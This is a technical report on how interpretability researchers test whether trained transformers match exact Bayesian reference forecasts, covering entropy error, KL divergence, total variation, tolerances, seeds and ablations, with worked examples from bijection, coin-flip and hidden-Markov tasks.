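# Testing Whether a Model Matches a Prescribed Reference: Validity Checks, Ablations and Statistical Significance in Interpretability Research

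## What it means to compare a model with a prescribed reference

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks produce their outputs, and many of its results are comparisons. Researchers choose a task simple enough that they can derive the best possible answer mathematically, train a network on it, and plot the network's behaviour next to that answer. When the two curves coincide, they report that the network behaves like, for example, a Bayesian forecaster or a least-squares estimator. The best possible answer is the reference, which researchers derive from the definition of the task, independently of any measurement on the network.

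Two overlapping curves can support several different conclusions, some much stronger than others. One small task is enough to show how they come apart.

### The bijection task

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) uses a guessing game based on one-to-one maps, or bijections. Each bijection sends every one of 20 symbols to one of the same 20, and never sends two symbols to the same one. A computer draws a hidden bijection at random and reveals it one pair at a time, showing, for example, that symbol 7 goes to symbol 12 and then that symbol 3 goes to symbol 5. Before each output appears, the forecaster sees the input and must give a probability for each of the 20 possible outputs. No input comes up twice.

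V is the number of symbols (here 20), and k is the position of the current guess. At position k the forecaster has received k − 1 complete pairs. An output that has already appeared cannot appear again, which leaves V − k + 1 candidates. The ideal forecast gives each of them the same probability. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, a follow-up paper by Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), shows this by counting. At the start there are 20! bijections, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, all equally likely. After k − 1 pairs, (V − k + 1)! of them still agree with everything revealed. For each unused output, (V − k)! of these remaining bijections send the current input to that output, so its probability is (V − k)! / (V − k + 1)!, which is 1/(V − k + 1).

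Statisticians call this forecast the posterior predictive. It averages the predictions of all hypotheses about the next outcome, weighting each by its probability given the data. Here the hypotheses are the bijections, and because every revealed pair is exact, the averaging reduces to counting the bijections that match all the revealed pairs.

To plot one number per position, Agarwal and colleagues use entropy, which measures how uncertain a forecast is. A forecast with probabilities p has an entropy of −Σ p log₂ p bits. This is 0 when the forecast is certain and log₂ m when it is uniform over m outcomes, so the reference curve for the bijection task is log₂(V − k + 1).

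| Position k | Pairs already revealed | Unused outputs | Probability of each | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 5% | 4.32 |
| 2 | 1 | 19 | 5.3% | 4.25 |
| 11 | 10 | 10 | 10% | 3.32 |
| 17 | 16 | 4 | 25% | 2.00 |
| 19 | 18 | 2 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 20 | 19 | 1 | 100% | 0.00 |

The curve falls slowly at first and steeply at the end. The first ten pairs remove exactly one bit, and the remaining nine remove 3.32. Agarwal and colleagues describe the curve as a staircase that loses one bit with each revealed pair, but by their own formula only the last pair removes a full bit, and the first removes 0.07. Dalal and colleagues correctly give the step size as log₂ of the ratio between successive numbers of unused outputs. The misdescription doesn't affect the reference formula, but the curve's true shape matters a good deal when deciding how closely a model must match it.

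The curve also depends on an assumption about how the computer draws the map. Dalal and colleagues consider a variant with 16 symbols in which half of the sequences come from rotations, maps that add the same number to every symbol and wrap around at the end, and the other half from arbitrary bijections. Suppose the first three pairs all fit one rotation. An arbitrary bijection would rarely produce this pattern, so the ideal forecaster gives the rotations a probability of 99.5% and has an entropy of about 0.06 bits for the next output. If all bijections were equally likely, its entropy after the same three pairs would be log₂ 13, or 3.7 bits. Each number is the correct reference for a different game, so a researcher who compares a network with one of them has to know which game the training data came from.

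### The network that plays it

The model in Agarwal and colleagues' main experiment is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (here, the symbols and a separator) and, at each position, outputs a probability for every token that could come next. It is a stack of layers, each with an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward part, which processes the result at each position separately. The attention part is divided into heads, each of which learns its own rule for which earlier positions to draw on. In the bijection task, a head could conceivably gather the outputs already used. This transformer is tiny by current standards, with six layers, six heads per layer, and about 2.67 million parameters (adjustable numbers).

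Training adjusts the parameters to lower the log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that the forecast gave to the output that occurred. The loss is 2 bits if that probability was 25%, zero if it was 100%, and infinite if it was 0%. Every training batch contains fresh bijections, so memorising particular maps does not help, and only the rule that all sequences share carries over from one to the next. The parameters stay fixed after training, so if the forecasts still improve from the first pair to the nineteenth, the improvement must come from the pairs in the sequence itself. Researchers call this in-context learning.

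Entropy and log loss are easy to confuse in this task because both equal log₂(V − k + 1) at position k for the ideal forecaster, which is the reference. They can differ for a trained network because its entropy depends only on its forecast, while its log loss also depends on the true output.

### Four claims that one plot can suggest

Agarwal and colleagues lay the transformer's entropy curve over the reference curve, and the two are indistinguishable by eye. To put a number on the match they use what this report calls the entropy error: take the absolute difference between the model's entropy and the reference's at each position, and average over positions. Somebody who looks at the plot might come away with any of these beliefs:

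- The model's average curve is close to the reference curve.
- The model's full forecasts are close to the ideal forecasts on each individual sequence.
- The distance between model and reference is smaller than some stated tolerance.
- The model computes its forecast in the way the ideal does.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistics in the field, calls sliding between claims like these an "estimand/claim mismatch", meaning that the quantity measured differs from the quantity the conclusion is about.

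### Average curves and individual forecasts

The claim about the average curve is the easiest to support. Testing it requires held-out test sequences, the model's mean entropy at each position, and the reference. But it can be true even if the model is wrong on every sequence. Suppose that at position 17, four outputs remain and the reference is 2 bits. On half of the sequences, the model splits its forecast evenly between two of the four candidates, for an entropy of 1 bit. On the other half, it spreads its forecast evenly over eight symbols, including four that are already used up, for an entropy of 3 bits. The mean entropy is 2 bits, which equals the reference.

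Psychologists have long known this problem from learning curves, which usually rise smoothly and gradually when averaged over many animals or people. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, an article on how animals and humans learn categories, recalls Estes's warning that a mean curve can come from an infinite variety of individual curves. If each subject discovers the rule suddenly but at a different time, the average still rises gradually. In neuroscience, *Slow or sudden* adds that group averages hide how quickly many individual animals go from novice to expert.

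The entropy error detects such a case only if the researcher takes the absolute difference on each sequence before averaging. The model in the example then scores 1 bit at position 17. If the researcher instead averages the entropies over sequences before taking the difference, the model scores a perfect 0. The formula that Agarwal and colleagues print has no index for the sequence, so the formula alone does not specify the order. They were aware of the danger, though, so they also plot eight individual sequences next to their references.

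A model can match the ideal entropy on every sequence and still make the wrong forecast. At position 19, for example, two outputs remain, and the ideal forecast gives each 50%, for an entropy of 1 bit. A model that gives 50% each to two outputs that have already appeared has the same entropy, so its entropy error is zero even though it gives no probability to either remaining output. Agarwal and colleagues concede that matching entropy is "necessary but not sufficient" for matching distributions. They reply that the task's structure leaves little room for forecasts with the right entropy and the wrong content, and that they also checked the full distributions. The check is more convincing than the argument about structure, since the example above fits the task's structure.

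Testing the claim about individual forecasts requires a measure that compares all 20 probabilities. One is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two forecasts' probabilities. It is 0 when the forecasts are identical and 1 when no outcome has positive probability under both. The model that puts all its probability on two used-up outputs is at distance 1 from the ideal forecast. Another measure is the KL divergence, the expected extra log loss from using the model's forecast when outcomes follow the ideal one, which is infinite in this example. The two forecasts must also be for the same sequence. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) compare transformers with Bayesian predictors on harder sequences. They run both on the same test sequences and take the difference in loss on each sequence before averaging.

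A similar problem arises in other tasks, such as regression, where researchers often compare only the single number that each predictor outputs for a new point. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, construct a case with two unknown coefficients and one data point in which this comparison fails. Under one set of prior assumptions, the ideal forecast for a new point has a single peak. Under another it has two peaks, but the mean prediction is the same.

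### How close is close

The claim that a model is close to its reference has no definite meaning without a numerical tolerance, the largest distance that still counts as a match. The researcher has to choose the tolerance before seeing the data, because afterwards it is too easy to choose one that the model happens to meet.

The bijection curve falls slowly at first, which makes it hard to choose a tolerance. A forecaster that ignores the sequence and always gives each of the 20 symbols 5% is exactly right at position 1 and only 0.07 bits too uncertain at position 2. Its average entropy error over the first ten positions is 0.39 bits. A forecaster that updates correctly but always one pair late has an average error of 0.22 bits over all twenty positions and just 0.09 bits over the first ten. A test on the first ten positions with a tolerance of 0.1 bits would therefore pass a forecaster that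 never takes account of the latest pair, even though 0.1 bits is small compared with the curve's starting value of 4.32 bits. A sensible tolerance is smaller than the error produced by the specific failures the researcher wants to rule out.

The measured distance is uncertain for two separate reasons. One is the choice of test sequences. Agarwal and colleagues use 2,000 held-out bijections, and another 2,000 would have given a slightly different number. The bootstrap estimates this variation by drawing 2,000 sequences from the test set at random with replacement, recomputing the entropy error, and repeating this many times. The spread of the results shows how much the error depends on which sequences were in the test set.

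The other source is the training run. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, including the initial parameter values, and training with several seeds gives several independently trained models. Resampling the test sequences for a single model cannot show what another training run would have produced. One seed is therefore enough for a claim about a particular network, but not for a claim about what transformers learn on this task. Either claim requires evidence that the distance, with its uncertainty, lies within the tolerance, and failing to find a significant difference does not show this.

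### The same forecast by another route

At least two procedures compute the ideal forecast in the bijection task. One lists all 2.4 × 10¹⁸ bijections, removes those that contradict a revealed pair, and counts the rest, which is impractical. Another records which outputs have appeared and divides the probability evenly among the others. Both give exactly the same forecast at every position in every sequence, so no measurement of the forecasts can distinguish them. Anyone who claims that a model computes "as the ideal does" therefore has to specify which procedure they mean.

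Agarwal and colleagues limit their claim of Bayesian inference to the function from inputs to outputs, and they argue separately for a particular internal mechanism, using evidence from inside the network. This caution is warranted because, in their own experiments, an LSTM, an older type of network without attention, reached nearly the same entropy error on this task as the transformer. Feder and Urbanke, whose transformers also come close to a Bayesian reference, write, "Agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation."

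Networks can produce the same behaviour with different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add two numbers modulo 59, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. The networks arrange the numbers on a circle. Some then add the two angles, as in reading a clock. Others average the two points and work out which slice of the circle's interior the midpoint falls in. Small changes in the architecture or in the starting values were enough to switch a network from one algorithm to the other. The slice method can be detected from the network's detailed scores, because the score for the correct answer depends on the difference between the two numbers. Checking only whether the answers were right would not have revealed it.

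He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, found a similar spread among networks that differ in fewer respects. They trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. The smallest set of internal units that carried the answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. They also constructed a pair of networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs follow the same probabilities when an experimenter sets the input and reads the output after a fixed delay. They prove that no number of such trials can tell the two apart. Recording a single internal unit identifies the network at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

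A claim about mechanism therefore needs evidence from inside the model. This most often comes from ablation, which means removing or replacing part of the network, such as a layer or a head, and measuring how the behaviour changes. If the entropy error jumps when a certain head is removed, the intact network was relying on that head in some way, but this alone does not identify the algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to enumerate every candidate explanation. They found that several different circuits (subsets of components) could each reproduce a network's behaviour, and that several different algorithms could pass causal tests on the same network.

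The other safeguard is to run the same analysis on a null system, one known to lack the claimed mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social perception in a dead salmon. The paper's example uses BERT, a language model, with entirely random parameters. A simple classifier could still predict to some extent whether a sentence was positive or negative from this untrained network's activity on 300 IMDb sentences. A researcher who ran that analysis only on a trained BERT could easily have credited the result to training.

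## Theory: where a reference comes from and how distance from it is measured

Training lowers a network's log loss, so the natural reference for a trained network is the posterior predictive, which has the lowest expected log loss of any forecaster given the same data. The proof that it is lowest also shows what the gap between the network's loss and the posterior predictive's loss measures, and when that gap can be negative.

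### Why the posterior predictive has the lowest expected loss

Suppose each sequence comes from a source with hidden parameters θ, such as a particular bijection or the bias of a coin. The researcher draws a new θ for each sequence from a fixed distribution, the prior. The forecaster sees only the history h, which is everything in the sequence so far. The posterior predictive given this history, p(y | h), averages over θ.

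The proof depends on the fact that p(y | h) is also how often y really follows h. If somebody collected every sequence that begins with h, whatever its θ, a share p(y | h) of them would continue with y. The expected log loss of any forecast q after this history is therefore

−Σ p(y) log₂ q(y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) + Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y)/q(y)].

The first term on the right is the entropy of the posterior predictive, which does not depend on q. The second is the KL divergence KL(p‖q). It can't be negative, because ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x. Substituting q/p for x gives Σ p ln(p/q) ≥ Σ p (1 − q/p), and the right-hand side is at least 0 because the probabilities in q sum to at most 1 over outcomes with p > 0. The divergence is 0 only when q = p. The posterior predictive is therefore the best forecast after any history h, so it is also the best on average.

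Agarwal and colleagues state this as a theorem and add that it holds for any architecture, so it doesn't establish whether a particular network can represent or learn the optimum. *TabMGP* (2025), a paper on Bayesian prediction with a transformer for tabular data, traces the result to Aitchison (1975), who minimised the KL divergence between the true source and the forecast, averaged over the prior. That quantity differs from the expected log loss only by the source's entropy, so it has the same minimiser. In both versions the forecast is optimal on average over the prior, which is weaker than being optimal for every θ.

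Even the best forecaster can often be wrong. *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026), which studies transformers that predict patterns on grids, gives the example of an ideal forecast that assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two outcomes. Always choosing the likelier outcome is right 90% of the time, while drawing an outcome at random from the forecast is right 82% of the time. Accuracy is also a poor measure of how far a model is from the ideal forecast. A model that assigns the likelier outcome 0.51 instead of 0.9 is still right 90% of the time if it always chooses that outcome, but its expected log loss is about 0.5 bits higher.

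### The gap is an average divergence

Subtracting the reference's expected loss from the model's removes the entropy term and leaves KL(p‖q) after history h, so the gap over a whole test set is the average of KL(p‖q) over histories. Feder and Urbanke build their comparisons on this identity. It lets a researcher estimate how far apart two full forecasts are using only the probabilities they gave to the outcomes that occurred.

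The total loss has three parts, which can be illustrated with a coin. Suppose the coin's bias, its probability of heads, is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. Someone who knew the bias would still lose 0.72 bits per toss, because the tosses are random. After one toss, the reference loses 0.90 bits on the next. The extra 0.18 bits come from not knowing the bias, and Feder and Urbanke call this extra loss regret. The gap is whatever a trained network loses beyond 0.90 bits, and it is the only part that better training can reduce.

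KL divergence depends on the order of the two forecasts, and only KL(p‖q) equals the gap. KL(p‖q) is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something that can happen, and KL(q‖p) is infinite if the model gives any probability to something that can't. Agarwal and colleagues label their values for the bijection task as the KL divergence of the model from Bayes, which is KL(q‖p). A transformer's output layer normally gives every symbol at least a tiny probability, including those already used, so KL(q‖p) would be infinite from the second position on. Their finite values must come from the other order or from a calculation that drops or replaces the zeros.

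### When a model beats the reference

The identity requires the test sequences to come from the training prior. If they don't, the gap can be negative even when there is no mistake in the analysis.

Suppose a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After one toss, the reference (the posterior predictive) gives a probability of 2/3 to a repeat of the first result. Averaged over the prior, it loses 0.918 bits on the second toss. A forecaster that always predicts 50% loses exactly 1 bit per toss, so its gap from the reference is +0.082 bits. If the researcher tests only on fair coins, the reference loses 1.085 bits because it still favours a repeat, and the gap becomes −0.085 bits. The 50% forecaster has a lower expected loss than the reference on every coin with a bias between about 0.29 and 0.71, which is 41% of coins under the prior, but the reference's advantage on the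 other 59% is larger overall.

Researchers often test a model with fixed parameters to see how it behaves in one particular setting. The reference still uses the full prior in such a test, so a model can beat it by favouring the setting the researcher chose. One of Feder and Urbanke's transformers, trained on biases of 0.2 and 0.8, beat its reference by 0.02 bits on coins with a bias of 0.4.

A curated test set causes the same problem if the researcher selects sequences by their parameters or by the outcome at the position being scored, because either selection breaks the identity. Selecting by history is safe because the proof holds for each history separately. For example, if a researcher scores only predictions that follow three heads in a row, the expected gap is still zero or more.

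Sampling error can also push an estimated gap below zero when the true gap is slightly positive. On 4,096 sequences from the full uniform prior, Feder and Urbanke measured a total gap over 256 tosses of −0.0002 bits, with a standard error of 0.0014. But if a gap on full-prior data is negative by many standard errors, the reference is wrong, the test data don't follow the stated prior, or the model has access to something the reference doesn't.

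### The prior defines the reference

The two kinds of coin have different references, although the tosses look alike. When the bias is 0.2 or 0.8, each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. The forecast therefore depends only on the number of heads minus tails and always lies between 0.2 and 0.8. When every bias is equally likely, the forecast of heads is (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), which depends on the proportion of heads and can approach 0 or 1. The last column of the table gives the KL divergence between the two forecasts, with the two-bias forecast first.

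| History | Forecast of heads, bias 0.2 or 0.8 | Forecast of heads, uniform prior | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 0.680 | 0.667 | 0.0006 |
| 2 heads | 0.765 | 0.750 | 0.0008 |
| 10 heads | 0.800 | 0.917 | 0.095 |
| 8 heads, 2 tails | 0.800 | 0.750 | 0.010 |
| 6 heads, 4 tails | 0.765 | 0.583 | 0.105 |
| 5 heads, 5 tails | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

One or two tosses barely separate the references. Long sequences separate them clearly when every toss lands the same way or when one side has a slight majority. With a slight majority, the uniform prior points to a nearly fair coin, which the two-bias prior rules out. Sequences with equal numbers of heads and tails don't separate the references at any length.

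The gap identity can be used to predict how this affects a test. Suppose a network has learned the uniform prior, and the researcher tests it on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. Averaged over the histories these coins produce, its expected gap is 0.0006 bits after one toss and 0.037 bits after ten. With a tolerance of 0.01 bits, the network would pass when predicting the second toss and fail when predicting the eleventh, so a test that stops after a few tosses can't show which prior the network has learned.

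The researcher also decides what information the reference is given. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, trained a transformer on a mixture of linear and non-linear regression problems and plotted its performance alongside that of two Bayesian predictors. One predictor has to infer the problem type from the examples, and the other, an "oracle", is told it. The gap between their curves shows how much performance is lost by having to infer the type, and the paper's theory predicts that this loss will vanish quickly as examples accumulate. The transformer isn't told the problem type, so the first predictor is the proper reference for it. A transformer that does worse than the oracle after two examples may still be doing as well as possible without that information.

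In all these cases, the researcher knows the prior because they wrote the program that generated the data. Nobody has such a prior for language models' training text, so researchers who want a reference there have to supply one, for instance by enumerating short programs.

### What each measure of distance can miss

The previous section described a model that gives 50% probability to each of two excluded outputs at position 19 of the bijection task, where two other outputs are still possible. The table covers this case and two milder ones. Squared error here is the sum of squared differences between the two forecasts' probabilities.

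| Model's forecast at k = 19 | Entropy error (bits) | KL(p‖q) (bits) | Total variation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% on the remaining outputs (ideal) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% and 40% on the remaining outputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.5% on each remaining output, 49.5% on each of two excluded ones | 0.08 | 6.64 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 50% on each of two excluded outputs | 0 | infinite | 1 | 1 |

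The worst forecast in the table has an entropy error of zero, while the slightly lopsided one has a larger error. The forecast in the third row is the more realistic failure, since networks rarely output exact zeros. If a model made that forecast at position 19 and was perfect everywhere else, its entropy error averaged over twenty positions would be 0.004 bits. Agarwal and colleagues report 0.003 bits for their transformer, so only their check of the full distributions could rule out such a failure.

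KL divergence and total variation both compare the forecasts output by output, but total variation depends on differences between probabilities, while KL divergence depends on their ratios. Total variation is the largest difference between the two forecasts' probabilities for any event, so a distance of 0.03 means that these probabilities never differ by more than three percentage points. If an outcome has a probability of 1% under the reference and one in a million under the model, the total variation can be as low as 0.01, while this outcome alone contributes 0.13 bits to the KL divergence.

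The order of averaging matters for only some measures. With the entropy error, averaging over sequences before taking the absolute difference lets errors of opposite sign cancel, as in the earlier example at position 17. Averaging first can never give the larger error, and the two orders agree only if every error has the same sign. Even without exact cancellation, errors that scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 bits will typically leave an average error of about 0.002 bits over 2,000 sequences. Nothing can cancel in the gap, because it is an average of divergences that are never negative. The mean difference in loss is the same whether a researcher subtracts within each sequence or subtracts the two means at the end, but subtracting within sequences makes the standard error easy to compute and usually small.

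When a predictor outputs a single number, as in regression, the usual loss is squared error, and the best prediction is the posterior mean. Wakayama and Suzuki use the counterpart of the gap identity for this case. Given the history, a model that predicts M has an expected squared error equal to the variance of the true value around its posterior mean m, plus (M − m)². The cross term drops out because deviations from m average to zero. They call the first term the posterior variance, which no model can reduce, and the second the Bayes gap. The same split holds for Bregman losses, a class that includes squared error and log loss. If the Bayes gap is zero, the model predicts the right mean, but the rest of its forecast may still be wrong.

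R-squared is 1 minus the ratio of the squared distance between two curves to the variation in the reference curve. For the same distance, a steeper reference therefore gives a higher R-squared. In the bijection task, the forecaster that always updates one pair late has an R-squared of 0.93 against the ideal entropy curve over the twenty positions. Some researchers use the same name for the squared correlation, which ignores any constant offset or rescaling, and by that measure the late forecaster scores 0.994. Both measures are unitless, so they can't be compared with a tolerance in bits.

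### Pinsker's inequality

A small gap does limit the total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality, in the form given in *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024), is

total variation ≤ √(KL/2),

with the KL divergence in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. One bit is 0.693 nats. The two forecasts may stand in either order inside the divergence, because total variation is symmetric.

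Researchers usually publish averages, and the inequality holds for them too. Applying it to each history and averaging shows that the mean total variation is at most the mean of √(KL/2). The square root curves downwards, so the mean of the square roots is at most the square root of the mean. Hence

mean total variation ≤ √(mean KL/2).

A gap of 0.01 bits on full-prior data is 0.0069 nats, so the average total variation is at most 0.059. Even this small gap allows the forecasts to differ by almost six percentage points on average. To guarantee an average difference of at most one percentage point, the gap would have to be below 0.0003 bits.

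*Pinsker's inequality for adapted total variation* (2025) compares a fair coin with a slightly biased one to show that the constant in the bound can't be improved, so the square root is not an artefact of a loose proof. If the biased coin lands heads with probability 0.55, its divergence from the fair coin is 0.00501 nats, which gives a bound of 0.05004 on a true distance of 0.05.

Pinsker's bound is useless for divergences above 2 nats, because it exceeds 1, the largest possible total variation. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, total variation ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), never exceeds 1, and it becomes the tighter bound at about 1.594 nats, according to *On f-Divergences* (2018). For the divergence of 6.64 bits (4.61 nats) in the table above, Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of 1.52 and Bretagnolle–Huber gives 0.995, while the true distance is 0.99.

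*Minimum KL-divergence on complements of L₁ balls* (2012) notes that there is no general bound in the other direction. A model that assigns zero probability to an outcome whose true probability is one in a thousand may be at a total variation distance of only 0.001, but its KL divergence is infinite. A small total variation therefore doesn't show that the gap is small. Some papers omit the factor of one half from the definition of total variation, which doubles every value. *Properties of a Generalized Divergence Related to Tsallis Relative Entropy* (2018), for example, writes the inequality with the plain sum of absolute differences. Putting such a value into the formula above can make a correct result appear to violate it.

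### The reference has errors of its own

For the bijection task, the reference is a formula that a computer evaluates almost exactly, so the 0.003-bit error of Agarwal and colleagues' transformer is a real difference between the model and the ideal. They mistakenly describe this error as smaller than single-precision noise in the reference. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so its noise on an entropy of 4 bits is below a millionth of a bit, and they calculated the reference in double precision anyway.

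Harder tasks have no such formula, so the researcher has to approximate the reference numerically. The gap identity also applies to the approximation, so on full-prior data its expected loss exceeds that of the exact posterior predictive by the KL divergence between the two. Subtracting this higher loss from the model's loss gives a gap that is too small, which makes the model look better than it is. If the approximate probabilities add up to more than 1, the gap can instead be too large.

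Sampling can bias the measured distance from a reference. If a program estimates the probability of the next token by averaging over random draws of the hidden parameters, the estimate may be right on average, but its logarithm will be too low on average because the logarithm is concave. The shortfall in nats is roughly half the squared relative error. A relative error of 10% gives a shortfall of 0.005 nats, or 0.007 bits, which is as large as many of the gaps that researchers want to measure. Using more draws per forecast reduces this bias, but using a larger test set does not.

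Feder and Urbanke therefore report a numerical error bound separately from the standard error across test sequences. For their sampled references, the bound is twice the numerical standard error plus twice the estimated bias from the logarithm. They accept an average only if its bound is below both a third of 0.01 bits and a quarter of the standard error across sequences. They also run every calculation twice, with different seeds and integration grids. In one of their harder settings, after 256 tokens, the gap was 0.0008 bits, with a standard error of 0.0018 and a numerical bound of 0.0006. These results support the claim that the gap is below 0.01 bits, but not that it is 0.0008 or even above zero.

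## Controlled experiments with an exactly known reference

In all the experiments in this section, the researchers generated the training data themselves and could calculate the reference exactly or almost exactly. The experiments differ in how much the researchers fixed before looking at the trained network, and so in how easily the comparison could have shown a mismatch.

### Transformers and least squares

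In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a 9.5-million-parameter transformer to do linear regression from examples in its input. Each sequence has its own hidden coefficients, a list w of 20 numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The transformer receives random inputs x, also lists of 20 numbers, each followed by its output w·x (the two lists multiplied entry by entry and summed), and then predicts the output for a new input.

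The outputs contain no noise, so 20 examples determine w exactly. With fewer, many values of w fit equally well, and least squares gives the one closest to zero. Because the prior is the same in every direction, this solution is also the posterior mean, which makes least squares the right reference for squared error. Garg and colleagues divide the squared error by 20, so a predictor that always predicts zero scores 1 on average. On this scale, the expected error of least squares after k examples is 1 − k/20, which falls linearly to zero at k = 20.

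The transformer's error falls at a similar rate. At 20 examples it is 0.02, where least squares has none, and at 40 it is 0.0006. The square roots of these errors give a typical miss of 14% of the outputs' standard deviation at 20 examples and 2.4% at 40. Garg and colleagues call this comparable to least squares but state no tolerance, so readers have to decide whether 14% is comparable.

Their plot shows 90% confidence intervals, computed from 1,280 test prompts with 1,000 bootstrap trials. If the errors are roughly normal, these intervals are about 16% narrower than 95% intervals would be. They reflect only the choice of prompts, not the variation between training runs. Each curve has its own interval, but the claim of a match is about the difference between the two curves on the same prompts.

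Two further checks support the result shown in the plot. The first tests whether memorisation could explain it. The transformer received 32 million coefficient lists during training, and a predictor that used the best of them would have an error of about 0.2. The transformer's error with 40 examples is below 0.001. Its error was similarly low when Garg and colleagues trained it on only 10,000 distinct lists, the best of which would give an error of about 0.5.

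The other check uses individual prompts. With the examples held fixed, the transformer's prediction is a function of the new input, and the gradient of this function should point in the same direction as the least-squares coefficients. Over 1,280 prompts, the two directions agreed almost perfectly. An average error curve could not have shown this agreement, but the check measures only the gradient's direction, not its size.

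### Bayesian wind tunnels

Agarwal and colleagues call a task a "Bayesian wind tunnel" if it has an exact reference and far too many hypotheses to memorise. Their examples include the bijection task and a task that uses hidden Markov models, in which a process moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. They use five states and five symbols, and draw new transition and emission probabilities for every sequence. Each sequence begins with a header that encodes these probabilities, so the transformer only has to infer the hidden state.

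The reference for this task is the forward algorithm, which keeps a probability for each state. At every step it passes these probabilities through the transition table, multiplies each one by the probability that the state would emit the observed symbol, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Unlike in the bijection reference, where uncertainty never increases, uncertainty here can rise when an ambiguous symbol arrives. Agarwal and colleagues define the reference entropy once for the next symbol and once for the hidden state, so it is unclear which definition their reported errors refer to.

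They trained the hidden-Markov transformer, which by their count has 2.68 million parameters, on 20-step sequences and tested it on longer ones. For comparison, they trained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) of almost the same size, which are feed-forward networks without attention. At each position, the MLP receives the whole preceding sequence as one long input.

| Task | Transformer, entropy error (bits) | MLP, entropy error (bits) |
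|---|---|---|
| Bijections, 2,000 held-out maps | 0.003 | 1.85 |
| Hidden Markov, 20 steps (training length) | 0.000075 | 0.409 |
| Hidden Markov, 30 steps | 0.0125 | not given |
| Hidden Markov, 50 steps | 0.0288 | 0.402 |

The match at the training length is extremely close. At 30 steps the error is about 170 times larger, and at 50 it is about 380 times larger but still below 0.03 bits. Agarwal and colleagues report that the error rises smoothly with position, without a jump at step 20, and conclude that the transformer learned a general procedure rather than one for a fixed length. The small errors show that much of the computation carries over to longer sequences. Whether the transformer still matches the reference at these lengths depends on the tolerance, which they did not set.

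The MLP is a weak baseline. In the bijection task as Agarwal and colleagues describe it, the MLP did worse than a forecaster that ignores the sequence and always gives each symbol a probability of 5%, which has an average entropy error of 1.27 bits. They acknowledge that stronger networks without attention might narrow the gap with the transformer. For full forecasts, they report an average total variation distance of 0.027 for new inputs in the bijection task and 0.018 for the hidden-Markov task. Both exceed what Pinsker's inequality allows for the KL divergences printed beside them. In a third task, regression with three coefficients and six noisy examples, the transformer's KL divergence was 0.034 nats (0.049 bits), against 0.22 nats for the MLP.

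They trained the transformer with five seeds to check whether the hidden-Markov result depended on a lucky run, and the error curves nearly overlap at all three lengths. They report no measure of spread between runs for the bijection error. Their comparison of architectures also lists a second pair of transformer errors, 0.007 bits for bijections and 0.049 for hidden Markov models. The hidden-Markov figure is about 650 times the error in the table above. They attribute it to a smaller model matched in size to the other architectures, but they put that model at 2.7 million parameters, so size can't be the reason. The training set-up may affect the error far more than the seed does.

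They also checked whether the transformer attaches meaning to the numbering of the hidden states. They shuffled the state labels in the tables, recomputed the reference, and measured the error again. The average error barely changed, but this would be true even of a poor network, because the distribution that generates the tables treats all states alike and a relabelled process is as likely in training as the original. The plot of individual processes is more informative. Its points lie close to the diagonal, which means that individual processes have nearly the same error before and after relabelling.

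### When the kind of rule is uncertain

Dalal and colleagues extended the method to sequences in which the forecaster must also infer the kind of rule, as in the mixture of rotations and arbitrary bijections described earlier. Their main test uses maps that swap symbols in pairs, so that if 7 goes to 12, then 12 goes to 7. Based on three seeds, they report that a transformer with 2.8 million parameters came within 0.01 bits of the reference entropy, both with ordinary integers and with symbols whose meanings changed from one sequence to the next.

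They also estimate the probability that the network implicitly assigns to each kind of rule, which it never outputs directly. In the rotation task with 16 symbols, three pairs that fit a rotation leave 13 possible outputs. If the network gives probability p to the output that the rotation predicts, the implied probability of a rotation is (p − 1/13)/(1 − 1/13). For p = 50%, this is 46%. The formula assumes that the network spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other twelve outputs. Because p alone can't show whether that is true, the estimate is useful only alongside a check of the whole forecast.

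A network might get these sequences right by favouring the smaller class of rules whenever it fits. Dalal and colleagues therefore compared pair-swapping maps with maps that return to the starting symbol after three steps, where neither class contains the other. The average error in the implied probability was below 0.001. This rules out a simple preference for the smaller class, but the comparison is still easy in another way, because once an earlier output comes up as an input, the next answer reveals the class with certainty.

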